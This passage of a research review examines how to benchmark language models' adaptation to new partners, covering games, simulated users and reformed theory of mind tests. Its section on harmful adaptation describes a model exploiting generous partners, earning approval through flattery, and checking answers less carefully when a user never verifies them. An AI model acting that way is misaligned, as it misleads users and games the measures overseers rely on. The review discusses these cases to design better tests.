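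The format is a bigger problem for testing whether a model adapts to a new partner. In each round, all the versions continued from the reply the user had ranked first in the previous round, so no version held a whole conversation of its own. Suppose one version asks a good question in round 1. If the user ranks it first, every version can use the user's answer in round 2. If the user prefers a reply that gives advice straight away, the question is dropped from the conversation and the user never answers it. The study therefore measured which single reply people liked best, and only partly tested whether a model gets to know someone.

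The experiment has other limits. Both base models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at turning a guess about the user into a useful reply. They may also make such guesses without being prompted, in which case the prompts would help even less. Simulated users are probably more patient than real ones, so misunderstanding a real user may do more harm than it did in the experiment. Two of the methods are prompts and the other two train on stories, so we can learn little from the results about a model that improved by practising with people.

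Even so, this is the most direct evidence we have on whether these methods help, and it is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve an assistant by training it on theory of mind stories. It doesn't contradict the Hanabi result. A model that understands its partners well may well both score highly on tests and work well with others, but training a model to answer test questions may raise only its score.

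### Should tests start from what users need?

The results may be weak partly because the stories test the wrong things. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* cites a review of 220 theory of mind tests for young children, in which about three-quarters dealt only with beliefs. Far fewer covered emotions, desires or intentions. Many tests for language models have inherited this focus, but when someone is going through a breakup, their feelings and wishes usually matter more than any false belief about where an object is.

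Only about a fifth of those 220 children's tests came with any evidence that they were reliable or measured what they were meant to. Psychologists also designed many of them to identify children who have difficulty understanding others, so there was little reason to expect them to rank chatbots by usefulness.

The paper proposes that researchers first study a model's real users to find out which behaviours they want, and then develop ways to measure those behaviours. In current benchmarks, people mostly write questions or provide a human score for comparison.

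Some signs of good theory of mind may be unwelcome. An assistant that guesses people's intentions too accurately could feel intrusive, and one that mirrors their emotions could seem manipulative. Someone using a navigation app probably just wants the right directions. In a user study by Gong and colleagues, several people thought it was "overkill" for a model to recommend professional help or a crisis line just because they had mentioned feeling down. That response may still be right for some users, so a test can't simply reward whatever most people prefer.

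The paper presents an argument but no new experiment, so it doesn't show that tests built this way would better predict usefulness. According to the paper itself, turning the varied wishes of many users into one practical benchmark would also be very hard. But the starting point is sensible, because there is no obvious reason why a benchmark that leaves out what users want would predict whether they will be satisfied.

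### Two people, two pictures

The paper also argues that people rarely understand each other at the first attempt. They make a guess, see how the other person reacts and correct it. Qiaosi Wang and Ashok Goel call this *mutual theory of mind*. In a conversation with an AI system, the person and the system each form a picture of the other, notice how the other sees them, and revise their picture as they go. Riemer and colleagues cite this idea as an inspiration for their measure.

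*ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), includes a good example by Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Goel. Their agent, SAMI, introduces students on an online master's course to others with similar interests. In the example, a student writes that they are an AI researcher in Atlanta but were born in Seoul. SAMI records Seoul as their current location and suggests people there. When the student points out the mistake, the agent traces it to the step where it picked out the location, changes its record to Atlanta, and explains what went wrong.

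A test of where the student lives would show only that SAMI got it wrong. The student may care more about how quickly SAMI corrects its mistake, because an agent that needs one correction is much less annoying than one that keeps suggesting people in Seoul. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* therefore suggests measuring how many turns a model needs to reach the right understanding, and how much its guesses improve with feedback. Some users in the study by Gong and colleagues wanted models to take a more active part in reaching that understanding. One complained that models "just jump into solutions" when they should ask questions first, as a computer technician would.

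Users also adapt to the model, which makes the model's own adaptation harder to measure. Suppose Ben notices that his assistant always gives short answers, so he starts adding "show every step" to each question. The answers now suit him much better, but only because he changed his questions. A researcher who tracked his satisfaction over time might credit the assistant. Riemer and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem by using partners with fixed habits, but they therefore leave out the partner's adaptation, which is half of mutual theory of mind.

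### When one right answer leaves people out

A multiple-choice test usually has one correct answer, often the one most people would choose. This works well for the question about Sally's marble but much less well for questions of taste or judgment. If most users are like Ana, the correct answer to a question about what "the user" wants will be "a short answer". A model could then get full marks while treating Ben as if he were Ana.

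This may be a common problem. Another paper in Alon and colleagues' collection, by Zhenze Mo and colleagues, cites a 2025 study in which human agreement was below 50% on 26% of benchmark items. Mo and colleagues built a test called SUITE to measure whether a model can predict the views of one particular person:

$$\hat{y} = f(P, C_u)$$

Here $P$ is a new situation, $C_u$ is a record of person $u$'s past writing, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction of what that person will think. The correct prediction can differ between two people who read the same situation.

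Mo and colleagues took their material from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others judge who was in the wrong. They chose 38 regular commenters, who had written more than 6,000 words each on average, and made 227 multiple-choice questions from their comments. Each question is about a commenter's verdict, the facts that mattered to them, or the principle that led them from those facts to the verdict, such as that responsibility matters more than privacy.

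To find out whether the models were really using what they knew about each person, the researchers ran the test in three ways. The model read the right person's past comments, no comments at all, or comments by somebody else. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Right person's comments | No comments | Someone else's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash | 55.5 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
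| Qwen-Plus | 53.1 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.3 | 40.1 | 53.7 |

The last column gives reason to doubt Mo and colleagues' conclusion that a person's history helps models match that person's reasoning. Having the right person's comments instead of a stranger's raised Qwen-Flash's score by only about seven questions out of 227, which could easily be chance. Llama did just as well with a stranger's comments. It did much better with comments than without them, but it seems to have learned how people on this forum tend to judge, and nothing about the individual.

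SUITE has other limits. The forum's users are mostly young, Western and English-speaking, and some apply different principles from one conflict to the next, which makes them hard for anyone to predict. The test is also static, since the model never talks to the person whose views it is predicting. But the comparison with a stranger's history, in the last column, is very useful. Without it, Llama's rise from 40.1% to 53.3% would have looked like good evidence that the model was learning about individual users.

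## What must a test of adaptation measure?

A model can do well in an interactive game without adapting to its partner. It may have one way of playing that suits every partner in the test, or it may just be very good at the game. A model can also understand its partner perfectly and still score low because it carries out the task badly. A useful test has to rule out these other explanations for high and low scores. Most of the methods needed already exist, but they are scattered across many studies.

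### Do different partners need different behaviour?

The partners in a test of adaptation have to differ in a way that changes what the model should do. If every user in the test is like Ana, we can't tell whether the assistant would adapt to Ben.

Riemer and colleagues give a formula for how much a task demands this. Draw two partners, $\pi'$ and $\pi''$, at random from those in the test. Take the best response to the first partner, $\pi'^{*}$, use it with the second, and see how much it loses per step:

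$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1,\,\pi',\,\pi''}\left[\frac{\Delta_{\text{Functional}}(s_1, \pi'^{*}, \pi'', T)}{T}\right]$$

If the answer is 0, treating one partner like another never costs anything, and the task can't reveal whether a model adapts.

The formula is easy to work out for partners that repeat a single action, if each action is equally likely. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, suppose the first partner always plays Rock, so the best response is Paper. Paper loses nothing if the second partner also plays Rock, 1 point per round if they play Paper, and 2 if they play Scissors. The other two cases work the same way, so the average is

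$$\frac{0 + 1 + 2}{3} = 1.0$$

In the Battle of the Sexes there are four pairs of partners. Matching a J partner's choice when the real partner plays F loses 7 points, and the reverse mistake loses 10:

$$\frac{0 + 7 + 10 + 0}{4} = 4.25$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting is the best response to both partners, so the answer is 0. (Riemer and colleagues state the first figure. The other two follow from their payoffs.)

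Adding a tit-for-tat partner fixes this. Always defecting loses 2.97 points per round against tit-for-tat. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round, which loses 1.98 points per round with a partner that always cooperates and 4.95 with one that always defects. With all three partners equally common, the formula gives 1.43 instead of 0.

One weakness of the formula is that a partner can have more than one best response, and the result depends on which one the tester uses. "Always short" and "start short, switch after a rejection" both earn 20 points with Ana, but with Ben the first loses 20 points and the second loses one. If Ana and Ben are equally common, the task's demand for adaptation is 0.5 points per question with fixed policies and 0.025 with policies that switch. The fixed policies are the right choice, because a policy that switches is already adapting.

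In larger games, testers can't work all this out by hand. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, developed a method for agents trained by reinforcement learning to play Overcooked and a football game. They train many candidate partners, then train an approximate best response to each one. They describe each best response by a list of numbers, $\theta$, which counts how often certain events happen in its games. To choose a varied group, they look for the partners with the highest *best-response diversity*:

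$$\text{BR-Div} = \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$$

The table $K$ records how similar each pair of best responses is. For two partners, if the lists are scaled to length 1 and their similarity is $s$, the determinant of $K$ is $1 - s^2$. It is 0 if the two partners need exactly the same help and 1 if the best responses have nothing in common. Two cooks might move around the kitchen very differently but both need someone to fetch onions, so a test would gain little by including both.

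The choice of task also matters. Wang and colleagues found that even agents trained only by self-play worked well with unfamiliar partners in two popular Overcooked kitchens, so those kitchens couldn't be used to separate good methods from bad ones.

### Which partners should a test use?

A model may do well with a partner because it encountered that partner in training. Testers usually prevent this by holding some partners out of training, but nobody outside the developer can do that reliably for a language model. Tit-for-tat, for example, is so well known that every large model's training data probably includes a description of it. Testers can greatly reduce the risk of prior exposure by generating a partner's habits at random for each game.

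Chirra and colleagues point out that varied, held-out partners may be nothing like those an agent will really meet, so their Hanabi tests included bots based on human play.

Tests are easiest to interpret when the partner's habits are fixed, because the tester can calculate the best response exactly and any change in the results must come from the model. Jing and colleagues kept their cooks' policies fixed for this reason. Partners that react are closer to real life, but the best response is harder to find because each move changes what the partner does later. Tests with human partners are expensive and their results are hard to repeat, and the person also adapts.

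Testing a model only with copies of itself requires no other partners, but the copies may do well together without either having to learn anything. Riemer and colleagues add that a model playing itself tends to produce a history of a kind already familiar to it. They preferred very simple partners partly because a language model would rarely behave as those partners do.

Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of test partner with people. They ranked five training methods by how well the resulting agents worked with human players, then ranked them again using artificial partners. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical:

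| Partners used in the test | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agents trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the methods that ranked first and fourth with people swapped places when tested with self-play partners. With only five methods and two kitchens, small differences in the table mean little, but a correlation of 0.10 is close to no relation.

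ZSC-Eval gives each partner its own preference by adding a bonus or penalty for certain events to the normal game score during training, so the partner still tries to cook. Wang and colleagues also include earlier versions of these partners, which score about half as much. Existing methods fell further short of the best response with the expert partners than with these moderate ones, and a test with partners of only one skill level would have missed this difference.

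The number of partners also matters more than the number of games. If a model plays 100 games with each of ten new partners, the 1,000 games show how it treats only ten partners. Jing and colleagues therefore average the 100 games with each partner and use those averages as the data.

### How lifelike are simulated users?

Most tests of conversation use another language model as the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check of this practice. The researchers used τ-bench, in which one model plays a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop and another normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer instead, on 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

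The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were easier to serve, tending to give all their details at once and to complain less when the agent made a mistake. They also resembled each other. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% for people.

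Simulated users who are too similar are an even bigger problem for testing adaptation than for testing customer service. If they are all polite, thorough and patient, one style of reply suits them all, so a model can do well without adapting.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person doesn't easily fix this. The researchers rated each simulator's overall resemblance to people from 0 to 100. The best scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. When they gave GPT-5-mini a description of how real customers behave, some of its behavior became more realistic, but its rating fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in that small trial. Using a more capable model didn't reliably help either. The people in the study were role-playing, so customers with their own money at stake may be even less like the simulators.

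The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shopping tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester could easily mistake a gap that large for a difference between two agents.

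People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. On the tasks where the agent had failed all five times with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because an agent that can do a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

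The differences between groups are harder to explain away. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A simulated population can therefore leave out the people to whom a model most needs to adapt.

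Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same. This seems a sensible compromise, but it works only if the human partners also differ from each other.

Checking a simulator is difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults, such as changing the user's goal, ending the conversation early or approving broken work, and tested four existing methods for judging simulators. Three of the methods caught five or six of the faults, and one caught none. None of the four detected when the simulated user favoured a particular agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own method caught all ten faults, but they had designed it with these gaps in mind, so it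 may miss others.

One of the ten faults can arise when a developer builds a simulated user from the record of a real person who was annoyed with a bad agent. The simulator may treat that reaction to one agent as a permanent trait and stay annoyed however well a new agent adapts.

### What should happen over time?

A total score combines how fast a model learns about its partner with how well it plays afterwards. Suppose one model loses 20 points in its first 20 rounds and none after that, while another loses a point every five rounds throughout. After 100 rounds, each has lost 20 points. After 1,000 rounds, the first has still lost 20, but the second has lost 200. A graph of the average reward in each round would show the difference much earlier.

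Jing and colleagues also summarised their graphs with an "adaptation gain", the average score in the last 20 games minus the average in the first 20. The graphs are still necessary because a model that adapted to its partner during the first game would have almost no gain.

A test should also change how the partner plays partway through, without announcing it. Suppose a partner plays Rock for 50 rounds and then Scissors for 50. One player expects the partner's most common move so far, and another expects the partner to repeat its last move. From round 2 to round 50, both players choose Paper and win. After the switch, the first player keeps playing Paper and loses all 50 remaining rounds. Its regret is about 100 points, no better than choosing at random from the start. The second player loses one round after the switch, for a regret of 2 points, and wins the rest.

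The change of user has to be unannounced because real changes often are. If Ben lends his laptop to Ana in the middle of a conversation, the assistant receives just another question. If the tester tells the model about the new user, the model only has to start again and doesn't have to notice the change.

But a model shouldn't treat every unexpected move as a sign of a new partner. Suppose a partner plays Rock 90% of the time and Paper 10%. Always playing Paper would earn an average of 0.9 points per round, while the player that counters the partner's last move would earn only 0.73. A good test therefore includes both partners that change strategy for good and partners that only occasionally deviate, and reports how many points the model loses with each kind.

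Few of the existing experiments do this. The partners in Riemer and colleagues' games and Jing and colleagues' kitchens follow one rule throughout.

### What is a good score?

Regret is hard to interpret by itself, even when it is measured carefully. When prompted with a plain question, Llama-3 70B had a regret of 0.444 in Rock, Paper, Scissors and 1.391 in the Battle of the Sexes. The second number is about three times the first, but the games use different point scales, so the two can't be compared directly.

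Three reference players would help. One is the best single policy, meaning the best way to play without paying any attention to the partner. Another is an informed player, who knows the partner's habits from the start. The third is a simple learner such as RMax. The first two give a natural scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{informed}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

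Each $R$ is an average reward over all the partners in the test. This score is an illustration devised here, not a published measure. A model gets 0 if it does no better than the best single policy and 1 if it does as well as a player who knew the partner all along. Applied to the published regrets against partners with a single action, it gives:

| Player | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes |
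|---|---|---|
| RMax | 0.917 | 0.940 |
| DeepSeek-R1, smaller version | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Llama-3 70B, plain question | 0.556 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3 70B, step by step | 0.787 | 0.293 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.029 | – |
| Random play | 0 | −0.214 |

On this scale, Llama-3's two results with the plain question are almost the same. Llama-2 gained almost nothing from having a predictable partner. Random play scores below zero in the Battle of the Sexes because always choosing J, which also ignores the partner, does better.

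In the Prisoner's Dilemma with these partners, the score is undefined because the informed player and the best single policy both always defect, so the formula divides by zero. This is appropriate because the task doesn't call for adaptation. When the two reference players perform almost equally well, small measurement errors would change the score greatly, so testers should also report the size of the gap.

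The simple learner is necessary because even an excellent newcomer needs time to learn. Over 20 questions, the assistant that starts short and switches after a rejection averages 19.5 points with Ana and Ben, so its score is 0.95. Over two questions, it averages 1.5 points, compared with 1 for the best single policy and 2 for the informed player, so its score is only 0.5. The assistant adapts equally well in both cases, but with two questions it has less time to benefit from what it learned.

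Wang and colleagues use a related measure, *best-response proximity*, which divides the model's reward by the best response's reward. It doesn't compare the model with the best single policy, which matters when the partner is very capable. Suppose a cook earns 40 points with no help and 50 with the best possible helper. A helper that does nothing still scores 40/50, or 0.8. If doing nothing is the best single policy, subtracting those 40 points gives a score of 0.

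They also average only the middle half of the results, which makes the average more stable but leaves out the partners with whom the model does worst. They recommend reporting the spread as well. For an assistant intended for public use, the bottom of that range may matter most.

In complicated tasks nobody knows the best response to a partner, so a tester has to approximate the informed player. The tester could train an agent with that partner, as Wang and colleagues do, or give the model a written description of the partner's habits. The description takes less work, but some models use such information badly. The informed player's score would then be too low as a reference, and a model could score above 1 without being very good.

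### Could the model do the task at all?

Overcooked, as a test of coordination with strangers, measured the wrong thing. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents trained by self-play did badly with strangers in the original game mainly because their training had covered too few of the game's possible situations. A stranger might, for instance, leave a plate where the agent's own copy never would, and an agent that has never seen a kitchen in that state may play badly whoever its partner is. The poor results had seemed to be a failure of coordination. They concluded that the original game was unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers, and made Overcooked V2 to replace it.

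To separate skill from adaptation, a tester can run the same task in three ways:

- the model works alone, with everything it needs
- the model works with the new partner and has a description of the partner's habits
- the model works with the new partner and has no description.

An assistant can fail to show Ben the working he wants for different reasons. If it can't write out a full solution even when asked, the problem is its maths. If it can, but still sends one-line answers after reading that Ben likes to see every step, it isn't using what it knows. The problem is in learning about Ben only if it succeeds in both of these cases but fails when it has to work out his preference for itself.

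The maze experiment and the household tasks by Juneja and colleagues both included such controls. These controls can also reduce the need to communicate, so they work better as a check that the task is possible than as a precise measure of how much difficulty adapting adds.

The tester also needs to vary the partner and the task separately. If Jing and colleagues had tried new cooks only in new kitchens, nobody could have told whether the networks struggled because of the cook or the kitchen.

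When the partner is a person, a test must also separate the model's adaptation from the person's, because the person may be doing all the adapting. A tester could give half the participants a version of the assistant that receives only the current message. If their satisfaction rises as much over time as that of the other participants, they have probably learned to write better questions.

### How can a tester ask about beliefs without changing them?

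Belief probes help to explain a failure, but answering them can change what the model does next. Xie and colleagues measured this effect by comparing two versions of their hide-and-seek game. The model gave only its move in one version, while in the other it first described the opponent's strategy, predicted the opponent's next move and named the best reply. Against the level-2 program, GPT-5.4's result as hider was 9.0 points per match higher (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1) when it answered these questions first. Its result as seeker was 1.7 points higher, which could be due to chance.

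The questions can also make the model play worse. Against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower per match as seeker and 32 points lower as hider when it had to answer them. This comparison is less controlled, because the two sets of matches also differed in other details of the prompts and software. Still, a test that puts questions into the game no longer measures the model as users will encounter it.

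The solution is to put the question to a copy of the model. Just before a decision, the tester saves the conversation, asks the copy, records its answer and discards the copy. The original then continues without having seen the question. This is impossible with a person but easy with a language model, because its only record of the interaction is usually text. It also works when the partner is human, because only the model needs copying. Asking several copies would show how much the answer varies by chance.

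The copy should see what the original sees when it acts. In Riemer and colleagues' basic prediction prompt, the model's own move for the current round came before the blank for its partner's move. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the model's move contained no information about the partner, who always played the same move. Yet Mixtral predicted 96.7% of moves correctly with this order and 92.0% when it had to predict before moving. This small difference came from the layout of the prompt, not from anything Mixtral knew about its partner.

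A probe must also come before the action it is meant to explain. The end-of-run questions in the household tasks came too late to explain the actions taken during the run.

### When is adapting harmful?

All of these measures count only the model's points, so a model can score well at its partner's expense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to a partner who always cooperates is to defect in all 100 rounds, which earns the model 1,000 points and the partner nothing. If the model cooperates instead, both get 800, but the model's regret is 2 points per round. Many people would prefer the model that cooperates, especially as a partner.

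A tester should report the partner's reward as well as the model's, because a single number would not show whether the model helped its partner or exploited it.

Measuring ability and inclination separately would also help. The tester could run each game once with an instruction to earn as many points as possible and once with the ordinary instructions an assistant receives. A model that exploits generous partners only when told to maximize points is much less worrying than one that does it unprompted. If a model doesn't exploit them under ordinary instructions, the first run shows whether it is being considerate or just hasn't noticed the opportunity.

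A test of adaptation can also reward flattery, which the user may enjoy. Suppose Ben asks for comments on an essay and accepts only replies that praise it. If the assistant earns a point for each accepted reply, praise earns the most points, and a model that learns this quickly will get an excellent score for adaptation even though Ben will hand in a bad essay. A simulated user that approves broken work rewards the same behaviour.

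Testers can reduce this risk by scoring the result separately from the user's approval, since the two often differ. In the customer-service experiment with 451 people, Zhou and colleagues found that users thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as successes, and had succeeded in 70.6% of those it counted as failures. Sometimes the user is right, for example when there was another acceptable way to solve the problem. In other cases, the user may not know that the agent changed the wrong booking.

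An assistant can also adapt by doing less. If it learns that a user never checks its answers, it can check them less carefully itself, and the user will accept them just as often. The user's approval would not reveal this change, so the test must also measure whether the answers are correct.

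## How could existing tests be rebuilt around new partners?

Some party games already contain most of what a test of adaptation needs. Players have to work out what a particular teammate means and then decide what to do about it, and the rules provide a score. Riemer and colleagues suggest four such games and explain how a tester could measure prediction and action separately in each. Action is always measured by regret, based on the team's score. The table shows what else differs:

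| Game | What the player has to predict | What the player still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Codenames | Which words on the table belong to their team | Whether to risk a doubtful guess now or save it for later |
| Hanabi | Which cards they are holding | What to do on this turn, given those cards |
| Taboo | How strongly this guesser connects one word with another | Which clues to try, since the rules ban some words |
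| Wavelength | What this partner associates with the clue | How this partner uses the scale |

In the game Wavelength, one player sees a target on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and a teammate turns a dial to where they think the target is. Katelyn Morrison and colleagues proposed the game as a test of mutual theory of mind in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). In their example, the scale runs from simple to difficult and the clue is "space travel". A rocket engineer and a ten-year-old might mean different points on the scale by that clue, so it helps to know the teammate.

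But Wavelength doesn't separate prediction from action very well, because the guesser's best move is to set the dial where they predict the target is. Riemer and colleagues count understanding how the partner uses the scale as extra reasoning, but their definition of literal theory of mind is broad enough to include it, since how the partner uses the scale is also a fact about the partner.

### One turn of Codenames

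The separation is cleaner in Codenames. Twenty-five words are on the table, and only the two clue givers know which belong to which team. One word is the assassin, and a team that picks it loses the game. Suppose a clue giver says "river, 3", meaning three of the team's words have to do with rivers. The guesser picks "bank" and "current", both right, and is now considering "bed".

At this point, the tester asks a copy of the model how likely each remaining word is to belong to its team. Suppose the copy gives "bed" an 80% chance, with a 10% chance that it belongs to the other team and a 10% chance that it is the assassin. Say that a correct word is worth 1 point, giving the other team a word costs 1, and losing the game costs 10. The expected value of guessing is then

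$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.3$$

so the guesser should stop and perhaps return to "bed" on a later turn. A model that picks "bed" because it is the likeliest word has made a good prediction and a bad decision.

If this clue giver has always avoided clues that could point to the assassin over several turns, the guesser can almost ignore the risk of picking it. With a 90% chance of a correct word and a 10% chance of helping the other team, guessing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, so the model should guess. "Bed" is the most likely word in both cases, so a tester who recorded only the model's top prediction would see no sign that it had learned anything about its partner.

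### Hanabi with hidden partners

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed a test of this kind for Hanabi. Each agent first studies ten games that teammates from a held-out pool have played with copies of themselves, and then plays with those teammates. This tests whether the agent can recognise a teammate's habits and adapt to them, although the teammates are no longer entirely new to it when play starts.

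In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained bots to play like people, using about 148,000 games from a Hanabi website. An entrant's agent plays 1,000 games with the bots and can then take a separate test of predicting moves in unpublished games between people. The bots respond to their teammate's moves within a game. Their habits are partly known, because all the human players followed the H-Group conventions and the researchers released 3,079 of the games.

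The table shows four of the methods tried in the two-player game. A lower prediction error means the agent gave a higher probability to the moves people actually made.

| Method | Average score (out of 25) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, with no human games | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Training to play well with an imitator of people | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Imitating people, then practising | 12.76 | 0.96 |
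| Imitating people | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The method that made the best predictions scored lowest in the two-player test. It learned only from the released games, and agents trained this way tend to fail in positions they haven't seen. Three mistakes end a game with a score of 0.

Riemer and colleagues want a slightly different comparison. The agent has just played with bots, but the prediction test uses recorded games between people, so learning a bot's habits during play wouldn't improve the agent's prediction score.

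### Three tests from 2026

Three newer benchmarks move away from the usual story and question in different ways. *ToMAS*, from September 2026, takes its questions from recorded failures of AI teams. In July, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. In June, Slater and colleagues had models give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects around. None of the three has a partner whose habits the model must learn:

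| Test | Does the model act? | Does the partner respond? | Is the partner new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToMAS* | No, it answers a question | No, the partner exists only in a record | No, there is no live partner |
| Rocca and colleagues | Yes, once | No, both players choose at the same time | No, it is a copy of the model |
| Slater and colleagues | Yes, over many steps | Only by following directions and watching | No, every character behaves the same way |

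ToMAS starts from logs of teams of language models that failed at tasks such as writing software. A log becomes a test item only if it meets four conditions:

- One agent has an identifiable role, belief, intention or piece of knowledge.
- Another agent acts without properly taking this into account.
- The log contains enough evidence to identify a better action.
- Someone can write a reasonably clear question and answer about it.

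Only 39 of 242 logs qualified. In one, a supervising agent handles account passwords, but the Spotify agent needs an access token. The model has to say what the Spotify agent needs and what the supervisor should provide.

The paper tests only Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on 28 further items. The model passed two both before and after training on the 39 items, because the training barely changed its weights. The marking is also crude. An answer passes if enough of its wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can fail and a wrong one can pass.

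The scores therefore mean little, but the items have the advantage of coming from mistakes that working systems made. A tester could make the items interactive by restarting the team just before each mistake and replacing the agent that made it with the model under test.

Rocca and colleagues' game does require a decision. Each player receives a profession, such as tailor or surgeon, and both see the same four words in random order: "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". They win only if they choose the same word. An option that people settle on without talking, because it stands out to both of them, is called a *Schelling point*, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Here it depends on who knows what:

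- If both know the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both jobs.
- If the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, they should choose "scalpel".
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

In every case, the prompts also tell each player what the other knows. The researchers ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, was nearly perfect in the first two conditions. Most of the others found the expected word in only about 20–30% of games in the second condition, usually because the tailor forgot that the surgeon didn't know the tailor's profession. In the third condition, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

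These results are preliminary, since each percentage comes from just ten games with one model, condition and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have given it an advantage.

Testing a model with a copy of itself is a bigger weakness. Two copies that always chose the first word in alphabetical order would win every game without reasoning about each other. In the third condition, six of their ten wins would be on the expected word. Rocca and colleagues partly guard against such shortcuts by counting unexpected matches separately and looking for success in all three conditions. They also plan to pair different models. To test adaptation, the game would need many rounds with a partner with a habit to discover, such as always choosing the word for their own job.

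Slater and colleagues' tasks require much more planning. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in the reception area. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop while she can't see it. This reverses the Sally-Anne task, because the model has to create a false belief instead of reporting one.

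There are 600 tasks, each with a matching version in which the model reads a story and answers questions about it. The table shows the percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed in the two versions, calculated from the published counts:

| | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
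| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| People | – | 54.8 |

These four models rank in exactly the opposite order on answering questions and on acting. Someone choosing among them by question score would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst of the four at acting. The question scores are so close that their order could easily change, but they did not predict how far ahead GPT-5 would be at acting. They did distinguish two older Claude models, which failed nearly everything in both versions.

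Some of the difference probably comes from planning. A model can answer questions one at a time, but when acting, it has to achieve every part of the goal at once. The task is also easier than it would be with people, because the characters go wherever the model sends them and never act on their own. Slater and colleagues suggest adding characters who don't always comply. If some had a habit of going back to check on the laptop, the model would have something to learn about each character.

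### Turning a false-belief story into a test of adaptation

The Sally-Anne task can also become a game in which the model has to learn about its partner. The version below is an illustration made for this report, not a published benchmark.

The partner is a simple program. In each round, it puts an object, such as a scarf, in a basket and leaves. While it is away, someone moves the scarf to a box. The partner then messages the model, "Please bring me the basket." Half of the partners mean the basket itself, and half mean the object they last saw in it. The partner accepts or rejects what the model brings, and the model scores 1 or 0. The model plays 20 rounds with each partner, using different objects. Because there are only two types of partner, the model can tell which type it has from the partner's first response.

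A fixed rule can't average more than 10 points. If a player brings the basket with probability $p$ in every round, and the right object otherwise, it scores $20p$ with one type of partner and $20(1-p)$ with the other:

$$\frac{20p + 20(1-p)}{2} = 10$$

A perfect adapter has to guess in round 1, when it has a 50% chance of being right, and then wins the other 19 rounds:

$$0.5 + 19 = 19.5$$

Now suppose the partner switches to the other type after round 10, without announcing it. The adapter gets round 11 wrong, learns from the rejection and wins the last nine rounds:

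$$0.5 + 9 + 0 + 9 = 18.5$$

A player that followed the partner's most common wish so far would average only 9.5. The tester should vary when the switch happens, because a model could prepare for a switch that always came after round 10.

The model could still take a shortcut by fetching the first object in the story, without following what the partner believes. To prevent this, in some rounds the partner should watch someone replace the scarf with a hat. The partner then leaves, and someone moves the hat. In these rounds, a partner that means the contents wants the hat, but a model that hasn't kept track of what the partner saw may bring the scarf.

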